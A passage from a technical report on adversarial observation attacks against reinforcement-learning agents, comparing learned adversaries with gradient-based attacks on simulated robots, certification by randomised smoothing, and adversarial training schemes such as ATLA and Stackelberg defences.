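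Tretschk and colleagues also found that a larger budget helped the attack only up to a point. Beyond that, the results became erratic, and they suspect that training failed to converge. A larger budget can't weaken an exactly solved adversary, since every smaller perturbation is still available to it.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, wrote down the merged decision process, with the same transition formula, a year before Zhang and colleagues, who describe the earlier paper as concurrent work. They don't need the constant C, because they allow the adversary only perturbations within a set distance of the true state. They also leave the adversary's reward open, so an attacker could try to drive a system into a chosen state, make it oscillate or make it waste energy. An attacker can solve the process exactly if they know the victim and the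 environment, or learn the attack from experience if they know neither.

They also derive the link with the critic attack that the ledge task illustrates. For a victim that always responds to an observation with the same action, the adversary's value for showing ŝ in state s is

−Q′(s, π(ŝ))

where Q′ is the victim's action-value function with the attack running. The adversary wants this value to be as high as possible, so it looks for the ŝ that makes Q′(s, π(ŝ)) lowest. The critic attack does the same with Q, the action-value function of an undisturbed victim. The formula has a practical use as well. The adversary can learn one value for each of the victim's actions, of which there may be only a few, instead of one for every false observation it might show. To do so, it has to be able to see the victim's actions.

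Russo and Proutiere computed the exact optimal attack in a 6 × 6 grid world where the victim walks to one of two corners. It kept the victim from ever reaching a corner from 27 of the 34 other squares. An attack similar to that of Pattanaik and colleagues, which tries to make the victim take the lowest-value action, succeeded from 26 squares, and one based on Huang and colleagues' method succeeded from 10. Steering the victim away from a corner does immediate harm and also leaves it in a worse position for the next step, so an attack that doesn't plan ahead can do almost as well as the optimal one. The ledge task is different because the most harmful plan begins by letting the victim do well.

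In results from 2019 on small control tasks, an adversary trained with DDPG outperformed the gradient-based attack by a larger margin. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the learned adversary cut a DQN victim's performance by 49.9 per cent, against 14.5 per cent for the gradient-based attack. Averaged over three victims, two of which were not used in the adversary's training, the loss was 28.5 per cent. Much of the harm therefore depended on learning how one particular victim behaves. In Cartpole, the learned adversary cut performance by 16.5 per cent and the gradient-based attack by 6.3 per cent. On a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, the losses were 10.4 and 1.0 per cent.

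An attacker who has the victim's weights can combine the two approaches. Russo and Proutiere let the adversary explore partly in the direction a gradient attack would take, instead of purely at random. In a separate MountainCar test, the victim averaged −103 without an attack and −135 under the gradient attack. An adversary that explored at random lowered the average to −163, and one that also used gradients lowered it to −174. They caution that the benefit of using gradients depended heavily on the training settings.

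### When the worst attack is feasible to compute

McMahan and colleagues extend the merging argument to an attacker who can also alter the true state, the victim's action or its reward. They divide each time step into four moments and let the adversary act at each one. The discount factor per moment is γ^(1/4), so a full step still discounts by γ. If the adversary can alter only observations, the process reduces to the one in Lemma 1.

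One experiment compares three powers an adversary might have over a victim in a 10 × 10 grid: falsifying its observations, directly controlling its actions, and moving it to a different square. The victim has 20 steps to reach the far corner, earns 1 for each step it spends there and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Without interference it scores 3. The adversary can act only in two unguarded regions of the grid. Falsifying observations there lowered the score to −100, the equivalent of five steps into lava. Controlling the victim's actions lowered it to −160. Moving the victim kept it from the goal but lowered the score only to 0, because the victim walked straight out of any lava it landed in. False observations did more harm than moving the victim because they led it to keep making the mistake itself.

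When the numbers of states, observations and actions are finite, the size of the adversary's process is polynomial in the size of the original. If the adversary can also alter rewards, these must take finitely many values too. An attacker with full knowledge can therefore compute the optimal attack in polynomial time, and one without it can learn a near-optimal attack from a polynomial number of samples. However, McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard in general.

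"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Walker2d has 17 sensor readings. If an attacker rounded each to one of ten levels, there would be 10¹⁷ states, far too many for a polynomial-time algorithm to be practical.

A second theorem, which doesn't depend on the number of states, covers environments whose transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of a list of features, provided the victim's policy is linear in the same sense. The adversary's process is then linear too, with at most one more dimension than the environment or the victim's policy, whichever has more. Dividing the process into four moments keeps it linear because each moment involves only one of π and p, whereas Lemma 1's transition formula multiplies them, and the product of two linear functions is quadratic. The theorem doesn't cover the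 simulated robots either, because their policies are deep networks, which aren't linear.

For those victims, the case for learned adversaries rests on experiments. Sun and colleagues warn that training an adversary directly may become intractable when the state space is large, and they designed a learned adversary, PA-AD, to avoid this problem. Russo and Proutiere faced the same problem in Pong, where the adversary would have had to choose a value for each of 7,056 pixels. They instead described the frame by four numbers, for the positions of the ball and the two bats, which required knowing in advance that these were the numbers that mattered. The adversary could shift one of them by a single pixel. After about 500 training episodes, the victim's score had fallen from the highest possible to nearly the lowest.

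## How much more harm do learned adversaries do, and how near are they to the worst case?

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with five other attacks on undefended PPO agents. Every attack had the usual budget for its task, and each score below is an average over 50 episodes. The scores are old, and a 2025 retest found wider gaps on its own undefended agents.

| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
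|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 5687 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |

SA-RL reduced reward the most in all four tasks, but Robust Sarsa achieved most of the same reduction. MAD cut the natural reward by 36 to 74 per cent, Robust Sarsa by 70 to 95 per cent, and SA-RL by 76 to 115 per cent. In every task, reward fell more between MAD and Robust Sarsa than between Robust Sarsa and SA-RL. Against these victims, an attacker therefore gained more from using a value function to identify harmful actions than from planning the whole sequence of false observations.

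A loss of more than 100 per cent means that the average score was negative. HalfCheetah and Ant lose reward at every step in which they move backwards. Zhang and colleagues report that these robots stopped and collected a small positive reward under Robust Sarsa, but moved backwards under SA-RL. They moved slowly, since HalfCheetah's score of −660 over an episode of up to 1,000 steps is about −0.7 per step, compared with +7.1 without an attack, and part of the loss may come from the task's small penalty for effort. An adversary can't drive Hopper or Walker2d backwards for long, because the episode ends when the robot falls. Hopper's score under SA-RL had a standard deviation of only 9 points between episodes, which suggests that the robot fell in nearly the same way each time.

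The table leaves out random noise, the critic attack and snooping. The version of the critic attack that minimises V(ŝ) did less harm than random noise in Walker2d (3424 against 3007) and HalfCheetah (5761 against 5486), which fits the earlier objection that a low V(ŝ) doesn't imply a harmful action. For snooping, Zhang and colleagues trained an imitator on 100 episodes of the victim's behaviour and ran MAD on the imitator. This attack did slightly more harm than MAD itself in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but much less in Hopper and Ant.

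They also attacked undefended PPO agents that had a recurrent network, which gives an agent memory. The gap between the attacks grew in HalfCheetah, where the agent earned a reward of 2899 under Robust Sarsa and −886 under SA-RL. In Hopper the attacks were almost equally strong, with rewards of 811 under Robust Sarsa and 784 under SA-RL. Robust Sarsa was the stronger attack in Walker2d, where it reduced the reward to 1259, compared with 1523 under SA-RL.

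### How hard each attack searched

The search for the SA-RL attack covered 100 to 200 adversaries per victim, which made it much larger than the search for any other attack. Robust Sarsa's score is the lowest from 30 value functions, and the remaining attacks had no such search.

Picking the lowest of many noisy averages makes an attack look stronger than it is. Under SA-RL, Ant's return had a standard deviation of 436 between episodes, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of 436/√50, or about 62. If 150 adversaries were equally strong and their averages differed only by luck, the lowest average would typically be roughly 160 points, or 2.6 standard errors, below the true value. SA-RL's lead over Robust Sarsa in Ant is 1,140 points, so luck explains little of it. In HalfCheetah the lead is 1,149 points, and luck could account for about 80. The result in Walker2d is less certain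 because luck could account for 190 of the 250-point lead, although Robust Sarsa's score benefited from the same kind of selection.

A larger search also finds better training settings, which makes the attack stronger but leaves open how the methods would compare with equal effort. The older attacks might have come closer with 150 value functions, or with many random starting points for MAD. The unequal effort isn't a problem for someone who wants to know how badly a victim can do, since the aim is to find the strongest attack by any means, but it matters more to someone deciding which method to use.

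The search also requires environment steps. Zhang and colleagues trained their ordinary PPO victims for 2 million steps, or 10 million in Ant, but don't say how long they trained the attacking adversaries. If each adversary trained for only a tenth as long as its victim, 150 of them would need 30 million steps in Hopper and 150 million in Ant, fifteen times as many as the victim. MAD needs no steps in advance. Once trained, however, a learned adversary needs less computation per perturbation than MAD, because it makes one pass through a small network while MAD computes several gradients.

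Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, found that a much smaller search can succeed with a different algorithm. To attack each victim, they trained about seventy adversaries with PPO but only four of each type with SAC, which reuses stored experience. When they retested 40 victims, a learned adversary forced the lowest score on 31 of them, and 20 of those 31 adversaries were trained with SAC. If each SAC adversary trained for as long as the paper's SAC victims (0.5 to 3 million steps), training four took 2 to 12 million steps.

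### Where gradient-based attacks did more harm

The retest also included PA-AD and a critic attack that uses projected gradient descent to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)) for SAC victims and V(ŝ) for PPO victims. The next table shows how often each attack led to the lowest average score in the two studies.

| Study and victims | Number of victims | Learned adversary | Robust Sarsa | Critic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
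| Zhang and colleagues, no defence | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, defended without a learned adversary | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, trained against a learned adversary | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, no defence | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, defended PPO agents | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, defended SAC agents | 16 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

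Learned adversaries were the strongest attacks against undefended victims in 15 of 16 cases. Their leads were also larger in the retest than in 2021. Undefended PPO victims scored lower under the best learned adversary than under the best gradient-based attack, by 489 points in Hopper, 1,600 in Walker2d, 2,379 in Ant and 3,575 in HalfCheetah.

Most of the exceptions involve defended agents. Of the five victims on which Robust Sarsa beat SA-RL in 2021, four had trained against a learned adversary. A likely reason is that this adversary had the same design as SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues also chose the test adversaries' learning rates from a range around those used in training. The four agents may have learned to resist that kind of attack in particular, while Robust Sarsa searched for weaknesses in a different way. The evidence for this is thin, because Robust Sarsa's lead in the five cases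 ranged from 244 to 539 points and was more than twice its standard error in only one.

In the retest, the critic attack was strongest against seven victims, all of them SAC agents with some defence. Nakanishi and colleagues explain this by the Q function that SAC trains alongside the policy. In several of their defended agents, the Q function learned its values under attack, so those values already include the harm that later attacks will do. A gradient-based attack that tries to lower them therefore has a long-term objective, even though it optimises only one step at a time.

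Russo and Proutiere's formula leads to the same conclusion. In the ledge task, a critic trained under the optimal attack would rate going forward at −9 instead of 11, so the critic attack would let the victim walk onto the ledge, as the optimal adversary does.

Nakanishi and colleagues tested their explanation in Ant by retraining two agents without an adversary in the updates of the value function. The critic attack had been the strongest against both original agents, but an SA-RL adversary was the strongest against both retrained ones. The score under the critic attack rose from 1487 to 3462 for one agent, which fits their explanation. It fell from 2757 to 1902 for the other, so the critic attack became more harmful to that agent even though it was no longer the strongest. Changing the value function also changes the policy that learns from it, so the experiment can't separate the effects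 of the two changes.

Two of the seven cases don't fit the explanation well, because the victims were SAC agents trained with a smoothness regulariser, and their value functions had never learned under attack. The critic attack beat the best learned adversary by 5 points in Hopper and by 252 in Walker2d, but in Walker2d the returns under both attacks had a standard deviation of more than 800, and each average covered only 20 episodes. Of the seven wins, only one, by 569 points in HalfCheetah, is both large and clearly outside the noise. Robust Sarsa's two wins in the retest, both against PPO agents trained with an extra value function for the worst case, were also within the noise.

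Even so, a developer has good reason to test an agent against the critic attack. A developer who trained the agent already has its critic, and Nakanishi and colleagues needed only ten gradient steps per observation to run the attack.

### What a score under attack can prove

Let J\*(π) be the worst-case return of victim π, the lowest average return that any adversary within the budget could force. For the robots, the score under the strongest known attack is only an upper bound on J\*(π), and the true value can be much lower.

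One victim in the retest shows how far a learned adversary can be from the worst case. This PPO agent for Walker2d, trained with a smoothness regulariser, earned a reward of 4323 without an attack. It still earned 4101 under the strongest SA-RL adversary trained with PPO, but only 293 under the strongest one trained with SAC. A tester who stopped after training dozens of adversaries with PPO would have concluded that the agent was almost immune to attack.

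SAC isn't always the better algorithm for training the adversary. Against the undefended PPO victim in Hopper, the best SA-RL adversary trained with PPO reduced the score to 871, while the best one trained with SAC reduced it only to 2828. Neither algorithm reliably found the strongest attack, so the lowest score from either could still be well above the true worst case.

For an undefended robot that falls over or runs backwards, the exact minimum has little practical importance. It matters much more for a defended agent, because a claim of robustness is a claim about how much return is left under the worst attack. Testing more adversaries makes such a claim more credible, but can't prove it. A proof needs a lower bound, a number L for which

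L ≤ J\*(π)

Certification means calculating such a bound, which must hold for every permitted adversary, including those nobody has thought of.

### Certifying a return by adding noise

The main approach, randomised smoothing, also comes from image classification. At each step the agent adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its observation s before the policy receives it. If an adversary shifts the observation by δ, the policy's input is drawn from a normal distribution centred on s + δ instead of s. When δ is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap almost entirely, so the policy usually receives an input that it could easily have received without the attack.

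The total variation distance measures how far apart the curves are. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between them, and for a shift of length ‖δ‖ it equals

D = 2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ = 0.05 and a shift of 0.01, D is about 0.08. Suppose the smoothed agent's return always lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.80 without an attack. The shift can't change the probability of any event by more than 0.08, so it can't lower the average by more than 0.08 either, and the certified return is 0.72. To obtain this figure, a tester only has to run the agent with noise. No attack is necessary.

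This calculation covers a single shift. Over an episode, an adversary can choose each new shift after seeing how the earlier noise turned out, so the standard argument for images no longer applies. Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi solved this problem in 2021. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) summarises their proof as reducing any adaptive adversary to one that uses its whole budget on the first coordinate of the first observation. The single-shift calculation then gives a bound for the whole episode. This budget limits the combined length of all the perturbations in an episode, whereas the robot tests allow a fresh change at every step.

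In the same year, Fan Wu and colleagues presented CROP, which can certify single actions as well as returns. It applies to agents that choose the action with the highest Q value. CROP averages each Q value over noisy copies of the observation, and such averages can change only gradually as the observation changes. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's choice can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

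r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

For q₁ = 0.9, q₂ = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, r is about 0.038. To certify the return, CROP can run many noisy episodes and compute a statistical bound, as Kumar and colleagues do, or it can search through the action changes that perturbations of a given size could cause. The search gives a tighter bound, but it follows more branches each time the agent's choice is uncertain, so it suits short episodes better than long ones.

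In 2020, Björn Lütjens and colleagues introduced a different method, CARRL. It computes the range of values that each layer of the network can produce when the observation varies within the budget. From these ranges it computes the lowest possible Q value for each action, and the agent takes the action whose lowest value is highest. This guarantees a minimum for the network's Q value, but not for the actual return, which the Q value only estimates.

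A smoothing certificate applies only to the agent with noise added to its observations, which acts on worse information than the original agent. More noise makes the certificate cover larger attacks but usually lowers the agent's return without an attack, on which the guarantee is based.

### Certificates for agents that avoid risk

An average return can hide a few disastrous episodes. Li and colleagues therefore certify a measure that also penalises variation. If R is the return of an episode, the measure is

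U = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], which is roughly E[R] + (β/2) Var(R)

where E is the average, Var is the variance and β is a negative number. A larger negative β means stronger aversion to risk. With β = −0.6, a policy that always returns 0.5 has a U of 0.5. A policy that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability has the same average, but its U is about 0.43.

To certify U, Li and colleagues start with the distribution of episodes that the smoothed agent produces without an attack. Searching directly through all the ways the adversary could change this distribution is too hard, so they do an easier search over the larger set of all distributions within a chosen distance of the original. They measure this distance by the total variation distance given above when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and by a related measure when it limits straight-line length. The minimum over the larger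 set can't be higher than the minimum over the adversary's real options, so the bound is still valid, though it may be pessimistic.

The larger problem is equivalent to one with only two unknown numbers, which a standard solver can find from sampled episodes. Li and colleagues then estimate the bound from a larger sample and subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability. The margin is proportional to √(ln(2/0.01) / 2M), where M is the number of episodes. For 10,000 episodes, the square root is about 0.016.

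The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. On its own this would be a serious restriction, since ordinary observation attacks continue throughout the episode, but the reduction by Kumar and colleagues makes it more reasonable by showing that using the whole budget at the start is the worst case for this kind of bound.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two simple control tasks, Lunar Lander and CartPole, and on a problem of deciding when to repair a machine. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified returns than agents trained for the highest average return, especially when the budget was large. The benefit had a limit in Lunar Lander, where the certified bound rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

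The repair problem suggests why avoiding risk helps against false readings. The machine's wear runs from 0 to 10. A repair costs 2, or 5 once the wear reaches the last stage. The best policy is to repair once the wear passes a threshold. An agent that avoids risk sets a lower threshold, so it still orders the repair when a false reading makes a badly worn machine look slightly better. The lower threshold leaves a margin for error, as does a route that keeps well clear of the traps in the grid world. But an agent that is too cautious pays for repairs long before they are needed.

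### The gap between the bounds

Li and colleagues didn't attack the agents they certified, so their experiments don't measure how far the certified returns lie below the true worst case. The formula for D shows how quickly the certificates weaken as the budget grows. In Lunar Lander, they used σ = 0.05 and budgets of up to 1. D is 0.38 at a budget of 0.05 and 0.95 at 0.2, where the bound has to allow for nearly all the probability moving to the worst episodes that the noisy agent produces. For most of the range of budgets, the total variation certificate can therefore guarantee little more than the return of those episodes.

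The robot tests use far larger budgets than that. In Hopper, an adversary can move the observation by a straight-line distance of about 0.25 at every step, so over 1,000 steps the combined length of the perturbations can reach 0.25 × √1000, or about 7.9. For Ant it is about 50. Even keeping D at 0.38 would require noise with a standard deviation equal to this combined length. If the readings have a standard deviation of 1 after normalisation, the noise would have to be about eight times as large as the normal variation in the readings for Hopper, and about fifty times for Ant. No agent could walk with observations that noisy, so at these budgets randomised smoothing can't give a useful lower bound to compare with the upper bounds from SA-RL and the other attacks.

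## How is an agent trained against a learned adversary?

Certificates can't guarantee a useful return at the attack budgets used in the robot tasks, so developers who want a robust agent usually train it under attack. Early attempts with gradient-based attacks mostly failed. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues instead introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which trains the agent against a learned adversary that keeps improving as the agent does.

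### The alternating procedure

ATLA combines ordinary PPO training with the SA-RL attack:

1. Create two policies, an agent π(a | ŝ) and an adversary ν(ŝ | s), each with its own value network.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and run the agent while the adversary perturbs every observation. At each step, record the perturbed observation ŝ, the action a, the reward r and the next perturbed observation ŝ′.
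3. Update the agent with PPO so that it earns more reward against this adversary.
4. Hold the agent fixed and collect a new batch as in SA-RL, with true states and negated rewards.
5. Update the adversary with PPO so that it does more harm to this agent.
6. Return to step 2.

The algorithm can update one policy several times before switching to the other. Zhang and colleagues updated each policy once per turn in all their experiments and did not tune this number.

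The agent and the adversary each need a separate batch of training data because each is part of the other's environment. Once the agent changes, data collected earlier no longer reflects how it behaves. PPO suits this scheme because it already discards its data after each update. An off-policy algorithm such as SAC would train on a mix of data collected against many outdated versions of the opponent.

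### Learning from the false observation

Zhang and colleagues found that the agent performed worse when they updated it using the true state s, which is readily available from the simulator, in place of ŝ. They made this substitution for both the policy and the advantage estimates. An advantage estimate measures how much better an action turned out than the agent predicted, and PPO uses it to determine which actions to make more likely.

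In the earlier example, the car steers right and hits a wall because its position reading is wrong. A policy update that uses ŝ makes the car less likely to steer right when it receives that false reading. An update that uses s makes it less likely to steer right when the reading is correct, which it may not have been doing anyway, and leaves its response to the false reading largely unchanged.

The case for using ŝ in the advantage estimates is weaker. A value function that uses the true state s doesn't bias the policy gradient, as long as the policy uses only ŝ. It could even give more accurate estimates, and the agent doesn't need it after training. Zhang and colleagues argue that using s departs from the SA-MDP framework. However, they report the effect of the two substitutions together, so the harm may have come mainly from the one in the policy.

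### Exploration and training time

PPO can include an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of action random. The ordinary PPO agents in the 2021 experiments were trained without one in all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that ATLA sometimes needed one, with a weight between 0.0003 and 0.01, because learning with an adversary is harder and takes more exploration. An agent that has nearly stopped exploring may also be slow to find a new response when the adversary changes its attack.

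The ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps in Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO agents trained for 2 million. In Ant, both trained for 10 million. These figures may leave out the batches used to train the adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that alternating between agent and adversary doubles the number of steps, and they list 10 million for their ATLA agents in the first three tasks and 20 million in Ant.

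### Why memory helps

When the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, which Lemma 2 of the 2021 paper specifies. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities stay the same. The observations are all the false states that the adversary might show, and the probability of observing ŝ in state s is ν(ŝ | s). In such a process, the best policy generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions.

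Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered squares, and the adversary always reports the square to its left or right, with equal probability. If the first report is 4, the robot is on 3 or 5. It then steps right, so it must be on 4 or 6. If the next report is 7, the robot must be on 6, but a report of 5 leaves both squares possible. Away from the ends of the corridor, each new report has a 1/2 chance of removing the uncertainty, so the chance that the robot is still unsure five reports after the first is 1/32. A robot without memory remains as unsure as it was after the first report.

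In general, an agent that knows the adversary can keep a belief b(s), the probability that it is in each state, and update it after every action a and observation ŝ′:

b′(s′) ∝ ν(ŝ′ | s′) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action has taken the agent. The factor in front raises the probability of states in which the adversary would often show ŝ′. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

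The controller that nearly cancelled the attack in the grid world has only eight memory states. Its current memory state determines its action, and each observation moves it to another memory state.

However, SARSOP, the planning program that found this controller, planned against only one known adversary. In the corridor, an adversary that always reports the square to the right is harmless once the robot learns to subtract one, but that robot would misread every accurate report. The near-perfect reward therefore doesn't show that the controller would withstand an adversary trained against it.

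### From the planner to a recurrent policy

Planners like SARSOP can handle only fairly simple environments, so for the robots Zhang and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM). This is a recurrent network that learns what to store from one step to the next. Theirs had a single layer of 64 units, and training could trace an error back through up to 100 steps. The agent's input is the history

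hₜ = (ŝ₀, a₀, ŝ₁, a₁, …, ŝₜ)

which contains the agent's own actions but only the perturbed observations. The policy gradient is then

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜⁿ | hₜⁿ) Rₜⁿ

Here θ stands for the weights of the agent's network, J(θ) is its expected return, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. N is the number of recorded episodes, n numbers the episodes and t the steps within them. aₜⁿ is the action taken at step t of episode n, hₜⁿ is the history up to that point, and Rₜⁿ is the return from that step onwards. Each term shifts the weights so that the action becomes more likely after that history, in proportion to the return that followed. (Zhang and colleagues print the reward of the single step in place of Rₜⁿ, which would ignore later consequences, but their PPO objective uses an advantage estimate instead.)

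The adversary's probabilities don't appear in the formula because they don't depend on θ while the adversary is fixed. Training therefore requires only episodes played against the adversary, whereas SARSOP requires knowing ν.

In PPO, each step contributes

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)A]

where ρ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, A is the advantage estimate, and c is a small limit. With c = 0.2 and A = 2, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases the contribution from 2 to 2.4, and raising it further gains nothing. The agent thus changes only a little before the adversary's next turn.

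An LSTM can still be sensitive to small changes in its input, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with a smoothness regulariser.

### The problem behind the alternation

Doing well against one adversary isn't the final aim. The designer wants an agent that does well against whichever adversary is worst for it:

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

where J(π, ν) is the agent's expected return when adversary ν perturbs its observations. Nakanishi and colleagues describe the target as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. It is also called a saddle point, because the return is at a maximum in the agent's direction and at a minimum in the adversary's.

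This aim needs care because there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state, as the three-state example at the start of the report showed. Researchers claimed in 2025 that such a policy does exist under a narrower threat. We can also use the example to see what training should look for. The second action earns 1 in state 1, and the first action earns 1 in states 2 and 3. The first action leaves the agent in its current state, while the second moves it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1.

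In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues check all eight deterministic memoryless policies. Six take the first action for some observations and the second for others, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong one, and their value is 0 in every state. Always taking the second action gives a value of about 33 in every state, and always taking the first gives 0 from state 1. All eight therefore do worse from state 1 than the coin-tossing policy, which has a value of 50 there. Randomness helps here, although an optimal policy never needs it in an ordinary Markov decision process.

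An agent does better still if it ignores the display and takes the first action with probability 0.9. Its value is then about 61 from state 1, 66 from state 2 and 63 from state 3. The values from states 2 and 3 are still below the 100 that an agent earns there by always taking the first action.

The conflict between starting states disappears if the designer chooses how episodes begin and maximises the average return over those starts, as training in a simulator does. If every episode begins in state 1, the best memoryless policy is the biased coin, with a value of about 61. No memoryless policy can do better because the adversary can always display state 1, which limits the agent to one fixed mixture of the two actions.

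An agent with memory, however, can get a return of 100. It takes the second action at the first step, which earns 1 and moves it to state 2, and takes the first action from then on. It only has to remember whether it has already moved. No adversary can reduce this return, because the agent ignores the display and tracks its position from its own actions.

### How taking turns can go in circles

Even when a good solution exists, alternation may not find it. Take the same three states, but let the agent choose only between trusting the display and inverting it. An agent that trusts takes the action that would be right if the display were true, and one that inverts takes the other action. The adversary can display the truth or swap the states, showing state 2 when the true state is 1 and state 1 when it is 2 or 3. The agent's value is then the same from every state:

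| | Adversary shows the truth | Adversary swaps the states |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts | 100 | 0 |
| Agent inverts | 0 | 100 |

Suppose that the agent takes its observations at face value and the adversary leaves them unchanged. The adversary then switches to swapping them, and the agent responds by inverting what it sees. The adversary goes back to leaving the observations unchanged, and the agent goes back to taking them at face value. These four moves return both to where they started, and the cycle repeats forever, with each new agent performing perfectly against the last adversary but failing completely against the next.

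PPO doesn't jump to a best response, so consider gradual changes. Let x be the probability that the agent trusts the display at each step, and y the probability that the adversary shows the truth. The agent's value is

V = 100[xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)]

The solution is x = y = 1/2, which gives the agent 50 whatever the adversary does. V rises with x when y is above 1/2, and rises with y when x is above 1/2. So suppose the agent adds 0.1(2y − 1) to x on its turn, and the adversary then subtracts 0.1(2x − 1) from y. Starting from x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, x and y circle the solution and return close to their starting point after about 31 rounds. They never settle, although their averages over a full circle are close to 1/2.

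The agent's score during this training would stay between about 40 and 58. But an adversary that knows x can limit its score to the lower of 100x and 100(1 − x). This worst-case score moves between 20 and 50 as the agent's policy cycles, so a developer who stops training at the worst moment gets an agent that scores only 20 against such an adversary. The score against the current training adversary therefore can't replace a test against new adversaries trained on the finished agent.

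An entropy bonus changes the outcome by pulling x towards 1/2. Even a small pull makes the two strategies spiral inwards to the solution. The bonus that Zhang and colleagues added for exploration may therefore also have steadied training, though they don't claim this.

This game doesn't prove that ATLA goes in circles on the robots. The robots' adversaries can't replace a state with its opposite, because the budget only allows small shifts. There may also be a cautious policy that does fairly well against every attack. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog the wide bridge is the better choice, and if false readings can't make the traveller fall off it, the traveller has no reason to switch again. PPO's updates are also noisy, and the return of a neural network isn't a simple product of two probabilities.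 These differences could reduce the circling or make it worse.

The 2021 experiments offer some indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that training reliably converged in all four tasks. They also tested one agent per task with the Robust Sarsa attack after each fifth of its training. The successive scores were 882, 1744, 739, 2550 and 3239 in Walker2d, and 716, 631, 1089, 3181 and 2244 in Hopper. The scores rise overall, but with large drops along the way. Circling could cause these drops, as could ordinary noise in training or differences in how well each attack was tuned.

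### Committing to a policy first

McMahan and colleagues formulate the defence as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The victim goes first because an attacker can study it before choosing an attack. If V₁ is the victim's expected return, V₂ is the attacker's, and BR(π) is the set of attacks that maximise V₂ against policy π, the victim looks for

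π\* = the policy that maximises min over ν in BR(π) of V₁(π, ν)

When several attacks are equally good for the attacker, taking the minimum means the victim assumes the one that harms it most. If the attacker only wants to harm the victim, V₂ = −V₁ and the problem reduces to the max-min problem above. An attacker with another goal, such as steering a vehicle to a chosen place, may respond differently.

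In the game of trusting and inverting, a victim that commits to x will receive the lower of 100x and 100(1 − x), so it picks x = 1/2 at once. It doesn't circle, because it evaluates each policy against the best response to that policy rather than against the last adversary it met. This requires finding a best response for every policy under consideration. ATLA could come closer to this by updating the adversary many times for each update of the agent, but that would take many more environment steps.

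For attacks, McMahan and colleagues divided each time step into four moments. To compute a solution, they add a fifth, when the victim chooses its action after seeing only the perturbed observation. This gives a turn-based game with hidden information, in which the best defence and the best attack both generally depend on history.

Finding even a nearly optimal defence remains NP-hard when both players are memoryless, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof shows that the defence problem includes a problem already known to be hard. Any partially observable decision process in which state s always produces the observation o(s) becomes a defence problem when B(s) contains only o(s). The attacker then has one option in each state, so finding the best defence means solving the original process. The difficulty therefore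 comes from the hidden state and would remain even against an attacker that never adapts.

This is a worst-case result. The perturbation sets in the proof can contain a single false observation, whereas those in the robot tasks are small boxes around the true state. The theorem does not establish how hard the defence problem is for such boxes.

McMahan and colleagues also identify cases that a computer can solve in polynomial time. All of them require that the victim sees the true state, so they exclude the attacks in this report. The attacker may still alter the victim's actions or move it to another state, and may alter rewards if these take finitely many values. If the attacker is purely adversarial, the victim can compute or learn an optimal policy that needs no memory. If the episode has a fixed length, the attacker may even have goals of its own, and the victim can still compute its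 best memoryless defence by working backwards from the last step. For a purely adversarial attacker that changes only actions, the calculation is

Vₕ(s) = max over a of min over a† of [r(s, a†) + Σ p(s′ | s, a†) Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

where h is the step, the sum runs over the next states s′, and a† is the action that the attacker substitutes for a. Suppose one action would be worth 5, but the attacker can turn it into one worth −20, while another would be worth 3 and the attacker can only reduce it to 2. The victim takes the second action and is sure of 2. It doesn't need to randomise, because the attacker sees its choice before responding. With false observations, the victim can't do this calculation state by state, because it doesn't know which s it is in.

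They tested a defence in the 10 × 10 grid where the attacker could act in only two unguarded regions. The defended victim passed between these regions, entering neither, and still scored 3, the best score possible without an attack. False observations couldn't have hurt it either, because the attacker could show them only inside those regions. The robots can't avoid their adversary this way, because it acts at every step.

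### A softer equilibrium

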